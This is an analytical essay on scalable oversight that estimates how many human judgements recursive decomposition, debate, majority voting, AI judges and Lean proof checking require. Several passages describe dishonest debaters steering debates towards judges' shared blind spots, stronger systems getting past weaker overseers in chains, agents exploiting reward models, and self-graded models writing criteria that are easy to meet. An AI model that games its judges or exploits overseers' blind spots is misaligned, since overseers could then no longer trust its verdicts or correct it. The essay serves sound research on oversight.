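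Guan and Hou's experiment can't show that the failure came from a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, as they claim, and not just from small scale. The main runs used a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The largest run used an eight-billion-parameter model and completed only 120 rounds of training in four days. A model that can't split a claim sensibly or estimate whether it is true doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, whatever the incentives are. Guan and Hou also kept the trees shallow and planted no hidden flaws in the arguments, so the debates didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

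## How many extra judgements does human error demand?

The counts so far assume that people always answer correctly once a question is small enough for them. In practice they sometimes make mistakes, and these add up across a tree. If a person gets each question wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a tree with N nodes has a 0.99^N probability of containing no mistakes. That probability is about 10% for a typical book in OpenAI's summarising project, which has 224 nodes. At that error rate, the billion-node tree would contain about 11 million wrong answers.

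One mistake doesn't always spoil the final answer. Ought points out that a mistake by the person at the top always does, but a mistake lower down does harm only if the people who use that answer aren't careful enough to catch it. Some arguments also hold despite a few wrong answers, like the claim that rested on 66 papers out of 99. But a long calculation or a contract may depend on every node, and the figures below assume this worst case.

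### The price of a second opinion

The obvious remedy is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer. Suppose k people vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong with probability ε, which is less than ½. On average, a share ε of the votes will be wrong. The majority can be wrong only if that share reaches ½, which is ½ − ε above its average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that the chance of this is at most

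e^(−2k(½ − ε)²)

The chance that the majority is wrong at one or more of N nodes is at most N times as large. To keep it below some limit δ, the tree needs

k ≥ ln(N/δ) / (2(½ − ε)²)

votes at each node. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the book needs 27 votes per node, or 6,048 judgements instead of 224. Other trees need the following numbers of votes per node, again with δ = 0.05:

| Nodes | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
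|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 18 | 27 | 106 | 421 |
| 11,111 | 26 | 39 | 154 | 616 |
| 1,111,111,111 | 50 | 75 | 298 | 1,192 |

The billion-node tree is about five million times as large as the book's, but it needs less than three times as many votes per node. Lowering δ to 0.01 only raises that number from 75 to 80. Less accurate voters raise it far more, because the formula divides by the square of how far their accuracy exceeds 50%.

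The formula also overestimates how many votes are needed. An exact calculation gives 13 votes per node for the book instead of 27, and 45 for the billion-node tree instead of 80. If people are wrong 1% of the time, three votes per node raise the book's chance of being free of mistakes from 10% to 94%, and five raise it to 99.8%. So if mistakes were independent, human error would multiply the work by a manageable amount.

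### The same mistake many times over

Voting works only if people are more likely to be right than wrong on each question, and high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 95% of people would answer each of 80 questions correctly, but only 30% would answer each of another 20 correctly. One person would get 82 of the 100 right on average. A very large group deciding by majority vote would get 80, because the majority would be right on all of the first 80 and wrong on all of the other 20.

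Even rare shared mistakes limit how much voting can help. Suppose people are wrong 1% of the time, but a tenth of those mistakes come from questions that mislead everyone. No number of votes will correct those mistakes, so the book's tree can be free of mistakes at most 80% of the time (0.999^224).

People who see the same fragment are likely to share a mistake. Twenty-seven people who read only the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* might all think that the man was proposing marriage. Ought worries about failures of this kind, in which nobody makes a mistake that they could notice from what they were shown. It suggests a command that turns the whole tree into data, so that people can ask questions about it, such as how much of the budget each part used. But Ought adds that reasoning about a huge tree one small piece at a time may be hard for the same reasons that solving the original problem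 that way is hard.

People can also share a mistake because they trust the same source. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

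GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so roughly 1,700 hours of research gave no better results than accepting every answer. After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. They did move less towards its wrong answers than its right ones, so the research had some value. But more people who had seen the same answer would probably have made many of the same mistakes.

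Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on an encouraging result from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people chatting with an unreliable model beat both the model and people working alone. In the transcripts for the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That raises the combined score without anyone catching the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can. This explanation doesn't fit the questions about long passages, which people had no time to read in full.

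### When judges hear both sides

Debate might stop people from simply trusting one source, but early tests with human judges gave mixed results. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates failed to help people answer questions about long passages in two experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than advice from a single expert when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped human judges substantially. The Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research, notes that recent experiments with people, such as Michael's, haven't used cross-examination.

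Later experiments measured what judges believed beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed factual claims about the disease in 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o and 448 sessions with a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after advice. For sceptics the difference was under five points and could have been due to chance.

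Voting can fail badly when the adviser argues for the wrong answer. In the 230 sessions where this happened, the judge started out right in 140 but changed their mind in about half of those, and overall accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. If judges were right 37% of the time on every such question, a majority of three would be right about 31% of the time, and a majority of 25 only about 10%. Judges were right 70% of the time after a debate, and three votes would raise that to about 79% if their mistakes were independent.

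Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, each of whom judged a single case about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. A single adviser made no significant difference to accuracy, but debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised it from 41.3% to 57.6%, only slightly better than a coin toss. At that accuracy, the formula requires about 730 votes at each of the book's 224 nodes.

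Carro and colleagues then used the individual answers to work out how groups would have voted. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. In another experiment, groups discussed the debate before each person gave a final answer, and accuracy barely changed, at 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had listed both confidence weighting and discussion as open research questions. These results favour confidence weighting, though Carro and colleagues call their findings on groups preliminary.

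Keeping only confident answers can also reduce the number of judgements needed. After a debate, 61.3% of individual judgements were right. Among the 27.6% made with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. If mistakes were independent, the book would need 330 votes per node at 61.3% accuracy but only 68 at 75%. Collecting 68 such confident votes would take about 250 judgements, which is still fewer than 330 even though nearly three quarters of them would be discarded.

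Carro and colleagues tested larger groups only with AI judges. Going from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven, with opposing beliefs written into their instructions, raised the accuracy of majority votes from 53.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Copies of one model are about as far from independent as voters can be, so this doesn't show that adding people to a human group would also fail to improve accuracy.

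### More raters or more questions?

In a tree staffed by people, every node needs an answer, so extra votes always add work. But developers who sample nodes could use 1,000 judgements on 1,000 questions with one rater each, or on 100 questions with ten raters each.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, studied this choice for tests that compare two AI models against human ratings. They built a simulator from real sets of ratings, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500 to find combinations that reliably detected a difference between the two models.

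Adding items generally helped more than adding raters when a test measured how well a model matched the majority opinion, but more raters were better when it measured whether the model captured the full range of opinion. Researchers usually use one to five raters per item, but Korn and Welty found that reliable results often require more than ten. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

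A simple formula helps to explain the advantage of more items. Suppose developers want a model's average score over n items with k raters each. If items differ from one another with variance s² and raters disagree about an item with variance r², the variance of the average is

s²/n + r²/(nk)

With a fixed budget, nk is constant, so the second term is too, and only a larger n reduces the first. The average of many single ratings can therefore be accurate even if each is unreliable, but one rating per item can't show whether people are split on that item. The version of doubly-efficient debate in which the judge must find out what share of raters would say yes is an extreme case, because all the extra answers have to go to one question.

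Korn and Welty's results are for benchmarks, and the best balance for training a reward model may differ. Neither choice removes a bias that all the raters share.

### When good answers differ

Voting is harder when a question has many acceptable answers. Three people could write three good summaries of a passage, and no two would match. For such cases, Christiano proposes reliability amplification, which combines several agents that usually work into a group that fails less often. Three agents talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

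Suppose each of three agents has a small chance ε of being bad. The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, and the chance that at least two are bad is about 3ε². If the good agents can't recognise a bad proposal, the group picks it a third of the time, so the failure rate is about ε, no better than with one agent. If they recognise it half the time, the rate falls to about ε/2. If they always recognise it, the rate falls to about 3ε², so a failure rate of 1% becomes about 0.03%.

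This has to make up for the reliability lost when iterated amplification combines many answers into one. Suppose each new level combines ten answers, which multiplies the failure rate by about ten, and three agents then vote and always spot a single bad proposal. A failure rate of ε becomes about 3(10ε)², or 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε starts below 1 in 300. A rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%, so the system becomes more reliable with every level. A rate of 1% rises to nearly 10% and then falls only to about 3%, and further levels make it worse.

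Using three agents at least triples the work, and each agent has less time to think about the task because it also has to discuss and judge the others' proposals. If a task takes several steps and each agent has its own plan, choosing one agent's first action commits the group to a plan that the others may not understand well enough to take over if that agent later fails. Christiano therefore wants the agents to develop shared notes that any of them could continue from. The method assumes that the agents are about equally capable, because a much smarter bad agent could persuade the other two.

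Like majority voting, it raises the error rate on questions that most agents get wrong. If each agent fails 60% of the time on some question, at least two of the three fail about 65% of the time.

### Chains of overseers

In some proposals, people check only a weak model, which then oversees a stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculate how often such a chain would succeed in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and give both players Elo ratings, as in chess. If every step has to succeed, the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

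In their simplest case, an increase in a model's general ability improves its skill as overseer and as opponent equally. Let D be the gap in ability between the first overseer and the final system, and a the advantage that the game gives an overseer against an equally capable opponent. With n equal steps, the chance of success is

[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]^n

For D = 1,000 and a = 600, this gives:

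| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Dividing a gap that is too wide for the overseer into twenty steps makes each step narrow but creates twenty chances to fail. The best number here is five or six steps, and more than a third of chains still fail. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, a single step is best, but with this gap it would work about 0.3% of the time.

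If people check only the first model in a chain of models, extra human votes do little for the chain as a whole, because they raise the chance of success only at the first step. The later steps depend on how well the models oversee one another. A six-step chain would need each step to work about 99.1% of the time to succeed 95% of the time.

Engels and colleagues also had language models debate and judge questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But Engels and colleagues estimate that at a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would normally win ten games in eleven, oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. The judges were AI models from 2025 or earlier, and the estimate assumes that each step is independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge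 that, in practice, one step could make errors in another worse or better.

### One verdict instead of 224

A debate puts only one question to a person, so random mistakes have far fewer chances to do harm than in a tree. If judges are wrong 10% of the time, a debate with one judge has a 10% risk of a wrong verdict, and a majority vote of three independent judges reduces that risk to 2.8%. Keeping the risk below 5% in the book's tree takes 13 votes at each node, or 2,912 judgements in total. The comparison assumes the debaters have found the right question to put to the judges.

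During training, developers may not need the extra judges. If a judge makes random mistakes with probability ε, a debater who should win does so with probability 1 − ε, so training still rewards honesty, by a margin of 1 − 2ε. Detecting this smaller margin takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many debates, which is 1.6 times as many when judges are wrong 10% of the time and 25 times when they are wrong 40% of the time. Learning by imitation lacks this protection, because a model that copies people also copies their mistakes and then builds on them at the next level, so Christiano thought imitation would need reliability amplification.

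If the judges share a bias, further debates reinforce it, because every debate on a question the bias affects rewards the wrong side. Debaters can also learn to steer towards these questions. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, a dishonest debater who has learned which ones could lead every debate to them, and the judge might then be wrong nearly every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in safety research done by AI systems, where training removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch and leaves those they are likely to miss. The online post of the same name adds that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

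Researchers at UK AISI propose a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true. The other, Bob, may choose a rule for replacing some of the human answers with whatever he likes, but the rule may cover at most a share ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up even if people were wrong about the worst possible share ε of questions. Settling the debate takes no extra human judgements, because Bob's replacements stand in for human mistakes.

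It is hard to decide which questions ε should be a share of. If it is a share of the questions people normally answer, trained debaters may end up asking strange ones that nearly all fall within that share. A reader of the post also pointed out that the questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Bob might therefore be able to reject all of them without exceeding his limit, and Alice would then lose even when she was right.

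Developers would also have to choose ε without knowing the right answers. The discussion under the post suggests two ways. They could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, but that would set ε by what still allows progress rather than by how often people are wrong. Or they could have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions and see how often the ordinary answers were wrong. That would take more human judgements, each much slower than an ordinary one, and developers would have to repeat it as training changed the questions debaters asked.

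## How far can AI judges replace human ones?

Extra votes and repeated debates take human time, so developers would like an AI to give most of the verdicts. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested training a reward model on people's verdicts in some debates and letting it judge the rest. They argued that the reward model could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and should therefore need less training data. Iterated amplification relies on a similar hope for H', that predicting a person's next step is easier than doing the whole task.

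With such a judge, a training run of a million debates might need only 20,000 human verdicts at first. But the debaters change as they learn, so the reward model needs new human verdicts on the kinds of argument they now make. Someone also has to measure how often the reward model is wrong. Irving and colleagues propose showing the same debate to the reward model and a person, and comparing their verdicts.

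Judging may also be easier for people than for the model that replaces them. Carro and colleagues found that debates corrected people's mistaken judgements but not those of weaker AI models. A small reward model may therefore react to a debate differently from a person, though training on human verdicts might fix this.

### Judges go out of date

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a trained judge performs when the models it judges improve. For each olympiad-style mathematics problem, the judges saw one right and one wrong answer and had to pick the right one. Some judges trained on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

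The researchers used three language models as judges and trained each in three ways. All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on newer answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points. Judges also did up to 10.2 points worse on problems they hadn't trained on, even when the answers came from the same models.

Retraining needed no human verdicts here because an answer key supplied the right ones. For debates about contracts, only people can supply them, so each retraining adds to the number of human verdicts needed. If a judge needs 20,000 verdicts at first and 5,000 more after each of ten improvements in the debaters, the total is 70,000. Developers may not need a full new set each time. Singh and colleagues found that, for two of the three models, an old judge trained further on newer answers judged them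 about as well as a judge trained only on newer answers.

A judge may go out of date faster when debaters train against it, because they learn to use the arguments it overrates. The agent in Leike and colleagues' Atari example learned to exploit its reward model in much the same way. Singh and colleagues tested their judges on answers from models that had never tried to fool those judges, so the results may understate how many new verdicts a judge would need.

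### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

Even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two better models get 90% and 95% right, including every question that the judge gets right. If developers mark the models against the judge's answers, the first scores 94% and the second only 89%, because a model loses a point whenever it avoids one of the judge's mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge always reverses the ranking under these conditions. They also calculated that if a judge is right 95% of the time, two models may have to differ by more than ten points before the judge's scores reliably show which is better.

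More verdicts from the same judge would repeat the same bias. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that removes the bias with a small number of human verdicts. Let Y be a person's verdict on a case (1 for acceptable, 0 for not) and f the AI's verdict on it. The AI alone judges N cases, and both the AI and a person judge another n, chosen at random. The estimate of how often people would accept a case is

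(average of f over the N cases) + (average of Y − f over the n cases)

For example, suppose an AI judge accepts 90% of 100,000 contract clauses. In a separate random sample of 400, it accepts 92% and people accept 86%. The AI is six points too lenient on the sample, so the estimate for all the clauses is 90 − 6 = 84%. The human verdicts alone would have given 86%, but the AI's higher acceptance rate on the sample suggests that the sample was slightly better than average.

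The method works better if it gives less weight to a poor judge. It can do this by multiplying f by a number λ in both averages. When N is very large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the n cases that people judged, and the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ²σ_f²) / n

where σ_Y² and σ_f² are the variances of the human and AI verdicts and Cov(Y, f) is their covariance. This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/σ_f², which leaves

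σ_Y²(1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. Human verdicts alone would give a variance of σ_Y²/n. So to get the same precision, developers need only a fraction 1 − ρ² as many human verdicts. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this as a rule of thumb for planning studies and note that no unbiased method can do better in this setting.

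| Correlation (ρ) | Agreement, if people accept half the cases | Human verdicts needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 750 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 360 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 190 |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 98 |

The middle column assumes that the judge is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad cases. When most cases are good, high agreement may be only weak evidence that the AI judges well. If people accept 95% of clauses and an AI accepts a random 95% without reading them, the two will agree about 90% of the time, but their correlation will be zero and the AI will save no human work.

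Real AI judges often fall in the upper rows of the table. In an experiment in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), AI preferences correlated only weakly with human ones, so the standard method gained little. Predicting which comparisons the AI and people would agree on, and relying on the AI mainly for those, helped more. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4. At 0.4, the formula counts each human verdict as 1.5 with five AI verdicts for each human one, and as 1.67 with unlimited AI verdicts.

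A panel of AI judges helps less than its size suggests. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation r, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, a panel of 32 is worth about two. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that real panels can shrink to a few effective votes in this way.

Developers also can't identify a judge's bias from its verdicts alone. If a judge usually picks the longer of two answers, it may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) recommends testing each judge on each task with a few trusted labels. In its tests of 15 AI judges, cheap ones strongly favoured long answers but the most capable ones didn't, so a correction that works for one judge could make another worse.

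These formulas apply only to averages, such as the share of debates that a reward model judges wrongly. They don't give the number of verdicts needed to train that model or determine whether a particular answer is right. For example, if one unfair clause makes a contract fail, knowing that 84% of clauses are acceptable doesn't help find the unfair one.

### When the judge is no better than the model

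An AI judge would be most useful for assessing a new model more capable than itself, but this is also where it saves the fewest human verdicts. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly, then ρ² is at most ½, so even unlimited AI verdicts can at most halve the number of human verdicts needed.

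The reason is easiest to see when the judge's error rate equals the model's. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its mistakes are 100 right answers that it also rejects. Only a person can then tell which of the 200 rejected answers are wrong. The judge correctly accepts the other 800.

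Without the judge, the variance of a human verdict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With it, only the fifth of answers that the judge rejected are uncertain. A person is equally likely to say yes or no to those, so the variance falls to 0.2 × ½ × ½ = 0.05. Developers therefore still need 0.05/0.09, or about 56%, as many human verdicts as they would without the judge. The saving would be smaller if the judge missed some wrong answers, because it would make fewer useful rejections and half of its rejections would still be mistaken.

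In tests with models from 2024, the saving almost always stayed below half, even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. It clearly exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are old now, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

AI judges can replace more human verdicts when judging is much easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could reduce the number of human verdicts needed by a factor of up to 20. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would make judging this much easier. If two strong debaters reduce a dispute about a whole contract to one clause, a weak judge may be right far more often than the model that drafted the contract. If debate doesn't make judging that much easier, developers will still need at least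 half as many human verdicts to measure how good the model is as they would without an AI judge.

### Choosing what people label

The factor-of-two limit assumes that people label a random sample. Developers can do better by choosing which answers people check. In the example above, if they knew that the judge's 800 acceptances were all correct, people would need to check only rejections, and about 111 human verdicts would be as informative as 1,000 random ones. But developers could know this only if people checked acceptances too. If the judge had accepted 10 of the 100 wrong answers, the same precision would take about 360 verdicts, half of them on answers the judge had accepted. Dorner and colleagues tested a method that combines AI verdicts with sampling from separate groups of cases. For the strongest models, the method rarely beat ordinary sampling from those groups by more than a factor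 of two.

Choosing which cases to ask people about can save more human judgements when the aim is to train a reward model. If the model already predicts with confidence which of two answers a person would prefer, it learns little from asking. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and used those estimates to choose which pairs of answers to ask about. They updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the language model did as well as one trained in the usual way on 200,000. Earlier methods had typically reduced the number of choices needed by a factor of two to five.

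Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate that a million choices would be as effective as a billion. In their experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made the choices instead of people. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also found that choosing questions carefully helped when the budget was small, but it too relied mainly on a stand-in for human annotators. Unlike a stand-in, people get tired and misread unusual questions. They may also disagree or make mistakes on the cases a model is least certain about, so each of those cases may need several votes, which would use up part of a tenfold saving.

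Some uncertain cases also aren't worth asking about. A reward model's ranking of two terrible answers may be uncertain, but resolving that uncertainty doesn't help improve a language model that never writes either of them. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore propose asking about the differences that matter most for improving the language model. For a simplified version of the problem, they proved limits on how much their method loses while it learns.

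Developers can't fairly test a judge on the cases they chose for training. A judge that is wrong on 30% of the hardest cases may be wrong on only 3% of all cases. To measure its overall error rate, developers need a separate random sample, or they have to adjust for how likely each case was to be chosen.

People could instead label only the easy cases, where they are quick and reliable, and hope that what the judge learns carries over to hard ones. OpenAI's book project benefited from something similar when it trained only on the first subtree. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained reward models on the easier levels of a set of competition mathematics problems and used them to select good solutions at the harder levels. But the judge may lose accuracy in the transfer. Singh and colleagues' judges, trained on weaker models' answers, were less accurate on stronger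 models' answers, even though the problems were no harder. When people can't judge the hard cases at all, they can't measure how much accuracy the judge has lost.

### A judge at every step

Long pieces of work again take more effort to judge, because a single verdict on the whole doesn't show where the work went wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, which took about 800,000 labels, or 11 per solution. When a model wrote many solutions to a problem, a reward model trained on these labels picked a correct one 78% of the time. One trained only on whether the final answer was right did so 72% of the time. Its labels came from an answer key and took no human work.

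Researchers soon found ways to label steps automatically. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues had a model finish a solution several times from each step, and treated the step as probably sound if the model often reached the known answer. This method can mislabel a step, since a model may recover from a mistake or fail after a correct step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that models trained on such labels were worse at locating errors than models trained on human labels. The method also needs an answer key, which people don't have for the tasks that recursive oversight is meant for.

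Systems that split up their own work have a similar problem. An agent may invent thousands of subtasks during training, none of which has an answer key. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, consider it too expensive to call a judge for every subtask, so they trained one model to split tasks, solve them and evaluate the results. Before handing a subtask to another copy of itself, the model writes a list of weighted criteria for success. A further run of the same model then scores the copy's work against the list. Writing the criteria first prevents the model from fitting them to that work.

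The external judge only helps the model learn to write good criteria. The researchers have the model attempt the same subtask several times from the same starting point, and the judge says which attempts succeeded. The model earns a reward when its criteria rank the successes above the failures. These are the results on a set of text games that involve coordinating several agents:

| What scored the subtasks | Calls to the judge during training | Games won |
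|---|---|---|
| The judge, at every node | 147,800 | 51.9% |
| The model's own criteria, with no training in writing them | 0 | 51.1% |
| The model's own criteria, after training | 43,700 | 60.3% |
| The same, plus a reward for splitting tasks well | 35,790 | 65.1% |

The first two rows are nearly equal, so using almost 150,000 verdicts worked no better here than relying on the model's untrained opinion of its own work. The judge was much more useful when its verdicts were used for training. This judge was an AI, but the same arrangement could save time with human judges. Even at 1.8 minutes per verdict, the average for a leaf comparison in the book project, a person would need about 4,400 hours to give 147,800 verdicts and about 1,100 hours to give 35,790.

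A program checked whether the agents had won each game, which kept the training tied to real success. Without such a check, a model that grades itself could learn to write criteria that are easy to meet. In a second test, agents crafted items from recipes. The success rate fell from 74.8% to 65.8% when the researchers added a reward for criteria that spread the scores widely, whether or not better work scored higher. For a contract or an economic policy, people would have to check the final result.

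In the crafting test, skills carried over only partly to harder tasks. The full system trained only on tasks of medium difficulty, where it succeeded 97.8% of the time. Its success rate fell to 78.9% on hard tasks, which needed longer chains of recipes, and to 6.1% on the hardest. Both tests used a small model with four billion parameters in artificial environments, and a larger model might do better or need less help from a judge.

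### Pieces a computer can check

A computer can judge some pieces without anyone having to sample or correct its verdicts. If a computer could check 90% of the leaves in the 10-by-10 tree, people would still have to make about 211 million judgements. The saving is large, but the human work would still grow tenfold with each level. A debate that ends at a leaf a computer can check needs no human verdict, but a dishonest debater has a reason to steer towards leaves it can't check.

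Mathematical proofs written in the language Lean are the clearest example. People have to trust only Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each finished proof, according to *Lean*, a presentation by the language's chief architect. Translating a proof into Lean used to take people a lot of work, but AI can now do it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate and verify OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow.

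People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they intended. In Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This looks right but is false, because these numbers include zero in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person who knows Lean can spot the problem in one reading.

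Anthropic's Lean proof of the theorem has 13 million lines. A person checking it 50 lines at a time would have to make 260,000 judgements. A computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory checked the proof instead, so people have to judge only the short statement of the theorem. The number of human judgements therefore depends on how long it takes to say what the theorem means, not on the length of the proof.

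Some statements are long too. The company Axiom recently used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. At 50 lines per judgement, checking those definitions would take 112 judgements, all by experts. According to the Xena post, its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false by accident, like the two-line version of Fermat's theorem, but a statement that claims too little could still have a valid proof.

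A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of the results it released in October 2026. In about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the code had passed the check could easily think that a computer had verified the whole result.

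Once experts have approved a definition, later theorems can use it without anyone having to check it again. Experts have carefully checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so if a statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, people only need to check the statement's own few lines. Newer subjects need more checking. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines that aren't in Mathlib, which would take about 200 judgements at 50 lines each.
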